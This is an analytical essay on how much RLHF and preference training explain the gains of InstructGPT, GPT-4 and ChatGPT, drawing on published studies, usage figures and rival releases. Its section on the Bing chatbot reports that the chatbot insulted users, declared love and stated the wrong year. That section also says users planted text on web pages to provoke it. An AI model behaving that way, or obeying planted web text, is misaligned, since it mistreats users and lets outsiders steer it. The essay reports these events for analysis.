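The models those customers used also differed from the paper's. The first beta model had only supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The January 2022 defaults, according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, had learned from the same human feedback data as the paper's models by "a similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI's later index of its models listed text-davinci-001, the first of the text-davinci series that followed the beta, as a product of supervised fine-tuning on labelers' example answers and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. That method uses human judgments to select good answers but involves no reinforcement learning. Customers' early enthusiasm therefore supports the value of fine-tuning on human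 data, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would have noticed the extra reinforcement learning step that defines RLHF.

InstructGPT came in several sizes, the largest as big as GPT-3, but much of the press got this wrong. AIwire's *Latest OpenAI GPT-3 Research Finds That Larger Models Not Always Best* (2022) and PC Gamer's *Human reinforced learning could mean 'more truthful and less toxic' AI* described it as a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Fortune (2022) called it much smaller than GPT-3. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model* reported that OpenAI sold access at prices from $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on speed and capability. That 75-fold price difference would have been hard to sustain if the small models had been just as good as the large ones.

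OpenAI's claim about cost concerned training, though readers of such reports could easily conclude that the company had found a way to run its service at a hundredth of the cost. A smaller model does take less computing to run, so a customer with simple requests might have saved money. Ouyang and colleagues argued that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, and limited this claim to "our customers' natural language task distribution". Leike left out that limit when he told AIwire that aligning the models made them more useful than training one 100 times larger.

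InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) came closer to the evidence, reporting that GPT-3 often did better on language benchmarks but that people preferred InstructGPT. It also said that human preference better predicts real-world performance. This was the writer's inference, and it holds better for a marketing email, which a reader can judge at a glance, than for a translation or a calculation, where a fluent mistake may go unnoticed.

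Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the open research group EleutherAI who had no part in the work, told VentureBeat that RLHF would probably become a standard method for many tasks. OpenAI continued the product line for years. When it retired text-davinci-001 and its successors, it gave customers until 4 January 2024 to move to a replacement, which it described as "an InstructGPT-style model".

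## Studies that separate preference learning from other causes

A later model can beat GPT-3 because it starts from a better base model, because developers fine-tuned it on good examples, or because they trained it on comparisons. A clean test of the third cause would hold the other two fixed and use the same amount of human labor for both models. Ouyang and colleagues came fairly close when they compared InstructGPT with a supervised model of the same size. InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. The evidence is rougher for the models that OpenAI sold under later names, and the answer depends on what is measured.

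### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. OpenAI's index of models describes text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002. Both descend from code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and source code. OpenAI made text-davinci-002, like text-davinci-001, by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and on model answers rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 using RLHF with PPO. Before the index appeared, outside researchers had spent months mistakenly attributing odd behavior in text-davinci-002 to RLHF.

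OpenAI did not design the pair as an experiment. According to the index, OpenAI generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the two may have learned from different data. Leike also said that the answers rated 7 out of 7 came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 had learned some of RLHF's effect by imitation, and the comparison understates what RLHF does.

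The broadest test was *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which compared six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, labeling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, but worse on classifying sentiment and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ye, Chen and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes a model's answers more like a person's without adding much to its understanding of a task.

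One of their datasets tests whether a model can identify what laptop reviewers thought of particular features. With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 86.4% and text-davinci-003 scored 83.8%. With three examples, they scored about the same, at 85.4% and 85.9%, while the base model scored 97%. On that task, both kinds of further training lowered accuracy, and RLHF lowered it no more than supervised fine-tuning did. However, the base model's lead is based on 100 test items, and Ye and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 items per dataset but text-davinci-003 on all of them. Small differences between the models therefore mean little.

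Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports more favorable results from smaller tests. Scale had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and ran the tests on a product it was selling, so it had an interest in the result. On 250 Yelp reviews, with four labeled examples in the prompt, the older model classified 91.6% correctly and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model was more than 30% more accurate than the older one and matched the score the older one got with examples. It could also write a rhyming poem, which the older model mostly failed to do. In a sample of 100, Scale's workers preferred the newer model's explanations of its answers about 75% of the time.

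The newer model also wrote about 65% more text for the same prompts. When Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, the newer model averaged 42 words and the older one averaged 23. Some of the extra text was useful, but labelers often favor longer answers, so length may explain part of the newer model's higher ratings.

On the day of the model's release, Leike similarly wrote that it "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. He had led the work and had reason to claim more. His statement, the flat results on the academic datasets and the gain without examples all fit OpenAI's earlier account of InstructGPT, that the training unlocks abilities the base model already has.

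### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI could make a cleaner comparison with GPT-4, released in March 2023, because it had both the base model and the finished one. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives their average scores on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, such as the bar exam. The base model scored 73.7% and the model after RLHF scored 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the exam results came mainly from the original training on text. According to its announcement page, *GPT-4*, OpenAI did no specific training for these exams, though the training data contained a minority of the problems.

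OpenAI left essay questions out of the test because it considered the comparison unfair there. Its way of collecting written answers favored a model that follows instructions. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it removes the kind of question on which a user would notice the difference between the two models.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), a study by researchers outside OpenAI who had access to the base model, compared it with the released version on sample questions from the three-part United States medical licensing exam. Each model's score was the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

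| Exam part | Base, no examples | Released, no examples | Base, five examples | Released, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 84.87 | 80.67 | 85.71 | 85.71 |
| Step 2 | 86.67 | 81.67 | 85.00 | 83.33 |
| Step 3 | 93.43 | 89.78 | 92.70 | 90.71 |

The base model scored 4 to 5 points higher without examples and 0 to 2 points higher with them. Each part has fewer than 140 questions, so the larger gaps amount to five or six questions each. But the base model leads in all of them, which suggests that post-training caused a small loss on this subject that an average over many exams could hide.

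Other measures changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it was far better. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that its rules disallow. This figure compares two products, not one model before and after RLHF, so a better base model may account for some of the difference. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had also added a safety reward based on GPT-4's own classification of answers as proper or improper refusals. The improvement in refusals therefore does not show how much human comparisons contributed.

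### Reliability

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × | accuracy − confidence |

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The first group has a gap of 0.2 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.1. Two models with the same exam score can have very different ECEs, and someone deciding when to check an answer needs the better calibrated one.

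The GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on a standard multiple-choice test, and OpenAI found that post-training reduced its calibration. OpenAI's report does not show which stage of post-training was responsible. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examines the stages separately on smaller open models. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions significantly harmed calibration, and longer training harmed it more. RLHF applied afterwards caused no significant further harm, however long it ran.

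*SuperHF* (2023) complicates this with a method that keeps the reward model but replaces PPO with supervised fine-tuning on the language model's own best-of-n answers. When training started from LLaMA, Meta's open base model, the calibration error (here a mean squared error) fell from 0.0212 to 0.0162 with PPO and to 0.0158 with the simpler method. When training started from a model already fine-tuned on instructions, PPO raised the error to 0.0102, while the simpler method lowered it to 0.0050. The harm to calibration therefore depends on the starting model and on how developers use the reward, and is not a fixed property of learning from human judgments.

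Later work has not settled the matter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF still damage calibration even when accuracy improves, though the evidence it cites is the GPT-4 report. More usefully, it explains why developers let this happen. Most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that guesses among four options averages 0.25 points per question, while one that abstains gets nothing, so developers who train for the headline score end up training for confident guesses.

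### A thousand good examples

If supervised fine-tuning on the right examples worked as well as RLHF, the reward model would be unnecessary. *LIMA* (2023), the best-known test of this idea, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without a reward model or preference comparisons. It proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in its original training and needs only a little more training to learn the form that users expect.

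People preferred LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52 times as many examples. They rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%, though both figures include ties. The comparison with text-davinci-003 shows that a company could have matched a commercial RLHF model of late 2022 on single answers without reinforcement learning. It does not show that RLHF was useless, because ties raised LIMA's score and the two models were built on different base models.

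LIMA was weak where preference data would probably have helped. It answered 80% of 30 test prompts on sensitive subjects safely, but only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It often refused openly harmful requests and failed when the user hid the intention. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its training examples, 20% of its answers failed, 35% passed and 45% were excellent. Most of the 1,000 training examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange, where readers vote on answers, and the researchers kept well-rated ones, so human preferences entered LIMA's training through the choice of data. Christiano had already made a similar argument about ChatGPT, that supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

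### AlpacaFarm and Llama 2

Dubois, Li, Taori and colleagues (2023) controlled the comparison more tightly in *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for testing methods of this kind cheaply. They started every method from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They then trained it further with several methods on 10,000 comparisons, and asked people to judge each result against text-davinci-003 on the same set of instructions:

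- The supervised model won 44% of the time.
- Supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 examples instead of 10,000 won 41%.
- PPO, on top of the 10,000 examples, won 55%.
- A version of the text-davinci-002 recipe, which continued supervised fine-tuning on the answers people had preferred, won 38%.

The last result is directly relevant to OpenAI's two models. Training only on the winning answers did not use the information in the losing ones, and it did not improve the model. The researchers had generated their example answers with text-davinci-003, so supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the one it was compared against. Only the models trained against a reward model outperformed text-davinci-003. The main weakness of this comparison is that PPO also taught the model to write much longer answers, which human judges tended to prefer.

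*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's open models, described the same contrast at a company's scale. Meta collected about 27,500 example answers and 1.4 million comparisons, and trained its chat model in five rounds of RLHF. The first four rounds used a best-of-n method like SuperHF's, and the fifth added PPO. In Meta's charts, the model improved in both helpfulness and safety with each round, and passed ChatGPT on both after the third.

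The scores in those charts came from Meta's own reward models, which Meta had trained its models to score well on. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, the lead over ChatGPT shrank, though the final model still won more than 60% of the time. In a separate human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Each round also brought new comparisons and a new reward model, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from the algorithm and how much from a million more human judgments.

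Touvron and colleagues also explained that they moved their spending from examples to comparisons because the supervised model's answers were often as good as the ones their labelers wrote by hand. Once a model writes as well as its labelers, it learns little from more of their examples, but they can still judge which of two answers is better.

A third test that year measured safety. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), GPT-4 judged whether the tested model or ChatGPT gave the less harmful answer to a sensitive prompt. The supervised English model lost 45% of the time, and after PPO it lost 24%. The Chinese model's loss rate fell from 37% to 29%. Both models still did worse than ChatGPT. The researchers reported loss rates, which can also fall when a model ties more often, and GPT-4 did all the judging in place of people.

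### Direct preference optimization

All these studies treat preference learning as training a reward model and then using it in some way. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that a developer can train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their argument starts from the objective that PPO works towards, the reward minus the KL penalty. For a given reward r, the best possible policy has a known form:

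π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

As before, ρ is the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. The best policy takes the starting model and raises the probability of well-rewarded answers, more sharply when β is small. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β × log Z(x)

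Nobody can calculate Z(x), since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Write d(y) for β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ), let A be the answer that the labeler chose and B the one that the labeler rejected, and the loss is

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp( −(d(A) − d(B)) )) )

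This is the reward model's loss, with rewards computed from the policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both values of d are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training makes answer A about 148 times as likely as before (a log ratio of 5) and B about 1/148 as likely, then d(A) is 0.5, d(B) is −0.5, and the loss is 0.31. A reward model that scores A 1 point above B has the same loss.

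The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so if A's fell to −5 and B's to −15, the loss would again be 0.31, although the policy had become less likely to give the answer the labeler preferred. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO scores new answers from the policy as it changes.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier work, with a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged its summaries better than the posters' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and in a smaller test people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the model, as in AlpacaFarm. A later study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that PPO did somewhat better than DPO on average and that better comparison data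 mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

DPO therefore separates the effect of human preference data from the effect of reinforcement learning, which the name RLHF combines. Most of the benefit seems to come from the human comparisons, and developers can get much of it with ordinary supervised training. A company's advantage would then lie in its collection of human judgments, because the method for using them was published and inexpensive.

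### Recent open models, stage by stage

Developers now often train a model in three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, by RLHF or a method such as DPO. Lambert credited preference training with "a smaller bump in capabilities" as well as better style. The last and newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program rather than a reward model or human judgment to check whether the answer is right, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests.

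Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) published scores after each stage in *Tülu 3*. This table covers their 8-billion-parameter model. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO on comparisons | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
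| HumanEval (writing code) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge's preference) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Training on comparisons nearly tripled the score from the AI judge, which was the largest gain. The exam score rose by less than 3 points, and the scores on code and safety fell. The measured effect of preference training therefore depends on the test.

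The differences between rows have understandable causes. Exam questions have four options, so if the base model already knows the answer, a warmer or fuller reply doesn't raise the score. Preference tests score the whole reply, which the comparisons trained the model to improve. Refusals depend on rules a company chooses, such as which medical questions its model may answer, so a model learns them from whichever training stage includes examples. The safety score fell here because the later stages trained mostly for helpfulness. Labelers aren't instructed to judge calibration, and they see the answer but not the probability the model assigned to it.

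The comparisons in Tülu 3 came from an AI judge rather than people, so the table is evidence about preference training in general and only indirectly about human feedback. The supervised model was also an intermediate step toward the final one, not the best model the same budget could have produced without comparisons.

Work from 2025 concentrated on the third stage. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training a base model with verifiable rewards alone, without supervised fine-tuning first, raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. No study of preference training had shown a gain of that size on an exam. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards on a card game and a street navigation task whose rules changed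 after training. In the navigation task, the score under the new rules rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. Both tasks have clear right answers, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as writing a helpful email.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) questioned how much models learn in the third stage. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. In a hypothetical case, the trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and a second one never, while the base model solves each 30% of the time. On one attempt the trained model averages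 45% and the base model 30%, but with 16 attempts the trained model still solves only the first problem, while the base model solves both almost every time. Users normally ask once, so they still benefit from the training even if the base model already had the underlying ability.

These newer studies show that reinforcement learning can raise exam scores a great deal when a program can check the answers, and the flat GPT-4 result of 2023 does not apply to this kind of training. The evidence for training on preference comparisons still comes mainly from people's ratings, instruction-following and tone. Lambert judged in 2026 that the many early attempts to replace RLHF with a little supervised fine-tuning had not held up, and that preference training remains a core stage for developers who want the best model, though it takes more computing, data and time. As a practitioner who helped build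 Tülu 3, Lambert has a stake in the method, but the AlpacaFarm and Llama 2 results support this view.

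## What the release and use of ChatGPT show

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained the model with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected the data. The post gives no test scores, no number of labelers or comparisons, and no experiment that leaves out a training step. The evidence for what RLHF did for ChatGPT is therefore indirect, such as how many people used it and how quickly rivals caught up.

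| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3 | A GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 |
| Example data | Answers to single prompts | Whole conversations, plus the InstructGPT data in dialogue form |
| What labelers ranked | Four to nine answers to one prompt | Two or more versions of one message in a conversation |
| Who could use it | Customers of the API | Anyone who signed up, free of charge |

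The trainers who wrote the example conversations played both the user and the assistant, and could use a model's suggestions. To collect comparisons, OpenAI randomly picked a chatbot message from conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

OpenAI also listed the model's faults and attributed several to the way it was trained. The model was wordy because of over-optimization and because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It sometimes wrote convincing nonsense, and OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to correct this. Example answers written by trainers could make the problem worse. For instance, if a trainer knows a date and includes it, a model that does not know the date learns to supply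 one anyway.

### Growth from 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT gained over a million users in less than a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), from the think tank ITIF, gives 57 million users by the end of December 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years, according to Hu's Reuters article *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023).

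UBS estimated its figure from web traffic rather than from a count of accounts. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, cites the bank's figure of 123 million monthly unique visitors. UBS also estimated an average of about 13 million visitors a day. That adds up to about 403 million visits over the 31 days of January, counting each person once a day, so the average user came on three or four days. Many users were probably trying out something they had read about.

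OpenAI has since published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including over 100 million who paid, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

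By then ChatGPT was a very different product. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that, according to an OpenAI product lead, early use was mostly writing and coding help, and people later turned to questions about places, products, finance and health, for which ChatGPT runs a web search. Subscribers in 2026 could also use agents that read their email and browse websites for them. ChatGPT had neither web search nor these agents in November 2022, so the latest totals are poor evidence about the training method used then.

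Anthropic disclosed only about 40 million customers, far fewer than OpenAI had, but it took in more revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, though the two companies have calculated revenue differently, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), an article from The Wall Street Journal. Both companies had trained assistants on human comparisons since 2022, so the method cannot explain these differences. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relayed the explanation that Anthropic's coding tool was popular.

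OpenAI's first subscription is also weak evidence of how much users valued RLHF, because the free version also used a model trained with it. In February 2023, subscribers paid $20 a month for early access to new features and a faster, more stable service that let them avoid overloaded servers.

### What changed at the same time

Several things separated ChatGPT from the models the public had known before it:

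- **The base model.** GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before the launch. Someone who remembered GPT-3 saw more than two years of progress in one day.
- **Dialogue.** The model could answer follow-up questions and correct itself when challenged. OpenAI taught this with example conversations as well as comparisons.
- **The free chat page.** Earlier models had reached people mainly through an API, or through a test page meant for developers.
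- **Fewer offensive outputs.** OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but it also used a separate filter to warn about or block some content.

The last item is most closely tied to the method, but even there the method deserves only part of the credit. InstructGPT had explained how to steal from a grocery store, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse requests of that kind. OpenAI used the same algorithm for both models, but it wanted different behaviour from ChatGPT and presumably asked trainers for different examples and rankings.

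Two other releases come close to testing single items on the list. Text-davinci-003 was also trained with RLHF, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* placed it in the same GPT-3.5 series as ChatGPT, yet only ChatGPT drew tens of millions of people. In August 2022, Meta opened a free chat page in the United States for BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conversations without PPO. It drew some mocking press coverage but nowhere near as many users as ChatGPT. So neither RLHF without a chat page nor a chat page with a weaker model and no RLHF was enough for mass adoption. But BlenderBot 3 differed from ChatGPT in its base model as well as its training, so its failure does not prove that it failed for lack of RLHF.

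Better experiments might not give each cause a fixed share of the credit either. In an invented example, a free chat page reaches 100 million people and an API reaches 5 million. With the better training, 40% of the people reached come back, and 10% do with the older training.

| | Older training | Better training |
|---|---|---|
| API only | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Free chat page | 10 million | 40 million |

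Without the chat page, the company would lose 95% of its 40 million returning users, and without the better training it would lose 75%. These losses add up to 170%, so they cannot be shares of one total. Adding the better training to the API gains 1.5 million users, but adding it after the chat page gains 30 million. A reader of this table could therefore correctly call RLHF either the cause of ChatGPT's success or a minor improvement, depending on the order in which the changes are added.

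Nobody has data for the other three cells of the table, because OpenAI released only one combination and the user totals cover only that one. Controlled comparisons of models before and after preference training found large gains in people's ratings and small gains on exams. These comparisons show how the training changed the answers, but not how many people would not have used ChatGPT without it.

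### The Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Within days, users published conversations in which it insulted them, insisted that the year was still 2022 or declared its love for them. It also called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Many observers wondered why it behaved so much worse than ChatGPT, even though both were built on OpenAI's models.

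In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern conjectured that the chatbot was a GPT-4 model that had never been through RLHF. Gwern suggested that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, and that live web results in its prompt made it even less predictable. If that is right, Bing Chat shows the result of building a chatbot from an excellent base model without training it on comparisons.

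Gwern later added that events had confirmed the guess. Microsoft did confirm in March 2023 that Bing ran on GPT-4, and one of its executives had already called the model the best OpenAI had produced. These statements identify the model but not how Microsoft trained it, so the absence of RLHF is still best treated as conjecture.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, suggested a rival explanation in Communications of the ACM. Microsoft might have put an existing RLHF system on top of a newer model and found that it did not work there. He was adding to a list by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, which included the possibilities that Microsoft had a filter but found it too annoying for a search engine, that it had switched a filter off to gather feedback, and that it had relied too much on written instructions to the model. If Marcus is right, RLHF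 would still be important, but it would be harder to transfer to a new model than the published recipe suggests.

Even if Gwern is right, the supervised fine-tuning may simply have been poor. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, did so less. Bing also read web pages while it answered, and some users planted text online to provoke it. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so nobody could attack it that way.

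Bing does illustrate the benefit of preventing rare, serious failures, which average test scores miss. A company answers for its chatbot's worst replies as well as its typical ones. If each of ChatGPT's 13 million daily visitors in January 2023 had held one conversation and one in 100,000 had gone badly wrong, there would have been 130 bad conversations a day, any of which might have ended up in a newspaper. Two models could have nearly the same benchmark score and still differ tenfold in how often such failures occur. If RLHF mainly reduces these failures, it could matter more to a business than the comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 suggest.

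However, Microsoft found a quick remedy without retraining the model. It kept the service open but limited each conversation to five questions, since long conversations were the most likely to go wrong.

### How quickly rivals followed

RLHF alone could not give OpenAI a lasting advantage, because several competitors had already adopted it when ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, more than seven months earlier, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They reported that their RLHF models did better than the base models on virtually all evaluations, expected them to be "more user-friendly and deployable", and saw little reason to deploy a model without such training.

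In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a dialogue assistant trained on human comparisons of its responses and on people's judgments of whether it broke a set of rules, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic also had a first version of its assistant Claude in 2022, which it kept for safety research. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, at least two other laboratories therefore had chatbots trained with RLHF, and OpenAI was ahead of them mainly in its willingness to let the public use one.

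OpenAI's public lead in RLHF-trained assistants lasted about three and a half months. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI announced GPT-4. Google opened access to its chatbot Bard a week later and was using RLHF on it by that summer. In July Meta let anyone download Llama 2, whose paper described the whole RLHF procedure.

At least some of these firms learned the method from OpenAI, which published it in detail in 2020 and 2022 and whose staff took it with them when they changed employers. Dario Amodei, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, left to found Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language, moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. Anthropic and DeepMind are therefore weak evidence that an outsider could copy the method quickly. Meta is better evidence, because less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch it had a model that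 people rated about as good as ChatGPT.

By then ChatGPT had an advantage that rivals could not gain by copying published methods, because people who had heard of any chatbot had usually heard of ChatGPT. Hu reported that analysts expected its viral launch to give OpenAI a first-mover advantage.

### The market for human data

Although the method was public, a company might still have gained an edge by buying better human judgments, and companies spent heavily on them. Meta bought more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, and in June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the contractor that had supplied labelers to OpenAI.

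That price covered much more than comparisons, so it can't be read as the market value of preference data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its new AI laboratory, and much of the press treated the deal as a way to hire him. Scale also labeled images for self-driving cars, held defense contracts, and sold example answers and evaluations. By 2025, laboratories were also paying specialists to write hard problems with checkable answers, for use in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No published figure separates spending on comparisons from the rest.

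Google, which was reportedly Scale's largest customer and planned to spend about $200 million with it that year, then moved to cut its ties, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the firm. Instructions to labelers reveal what a laboratory wants its next model to do, and neither company wanted a competitor to own half of the firm that received them. Both evidently considered their data valuable and partly secret. But they could take the work to other vendors, such as Surge AI, which reportedly earned more than Scale in 2024. When several competitors can buy similar labor from the same few suppliers, the supply of labor is unlikely to give any of them a lasting advantage. Such an advantage would have to come from the instructions, the checking of answers and the choice of prompts, which outsiders cannot see.

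### Rankings by users' votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere started in 2023, comes closest to a public measure of what preference training aims at. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site, later renamed LMArena, turns the votes into ratings with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, rescaled to look like chess ratings:

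P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

R is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means that voters choose the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a gap of 1 on the reward model's scale equals about 174 points.

An early table, from May 2023, put GPT-4 first with 1,274 points, Claude second with 1,224 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model for chat third with 1,155. Voters would therefore have chosen Claude over GPT-3.5 about 60% of the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, a rival ranked above the model behind its free version, though ChatGPT still had far more users. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, came fourth with 1,083 points and would have beaten GPT-3.5 about 40% of the time. University researchers had fine-tuned it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, without collecting any comparisons of their own. A small team could therefore imitate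 ChatGPT's answers and capture a good part of what OpenAI's labelers had taught its model.

Like labelers, voters tended to prefer long answers with headings and lists, and in 2024 the site added an optional correction for style. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which was not the version it released. The released version later entered at about 32nd. Conversational tuning can therefore add many votes, so votes are not a reliable measure of general quality.

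*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the site that month. It reported that a few large companies could test many private versions and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates it even when the versions are equally good. If the measured ratings of 27 such versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data from the site, which a company can use to train for the kinds of prompts that voters like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

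The Arena rankings are therefore an unreliable guide to small differences between companies. They are more useful for showing broadly that the leading commercial models, all of which had been through some form of preference training, still swapped places from month to month.

### Advantage or entry requirement

Preference training probably gave OpenAI a brief advantage. At the end of 2022, it was the only company that let the public talk to a strong model trained this way, and the InstructGPT experiments make it likely that the training led people to prefer the model's answers. The advantage depended on OpenAI's decision to release its chatbot while others held theirs back, and by the spring of 2023 the training method no longer set OpenAI apart.

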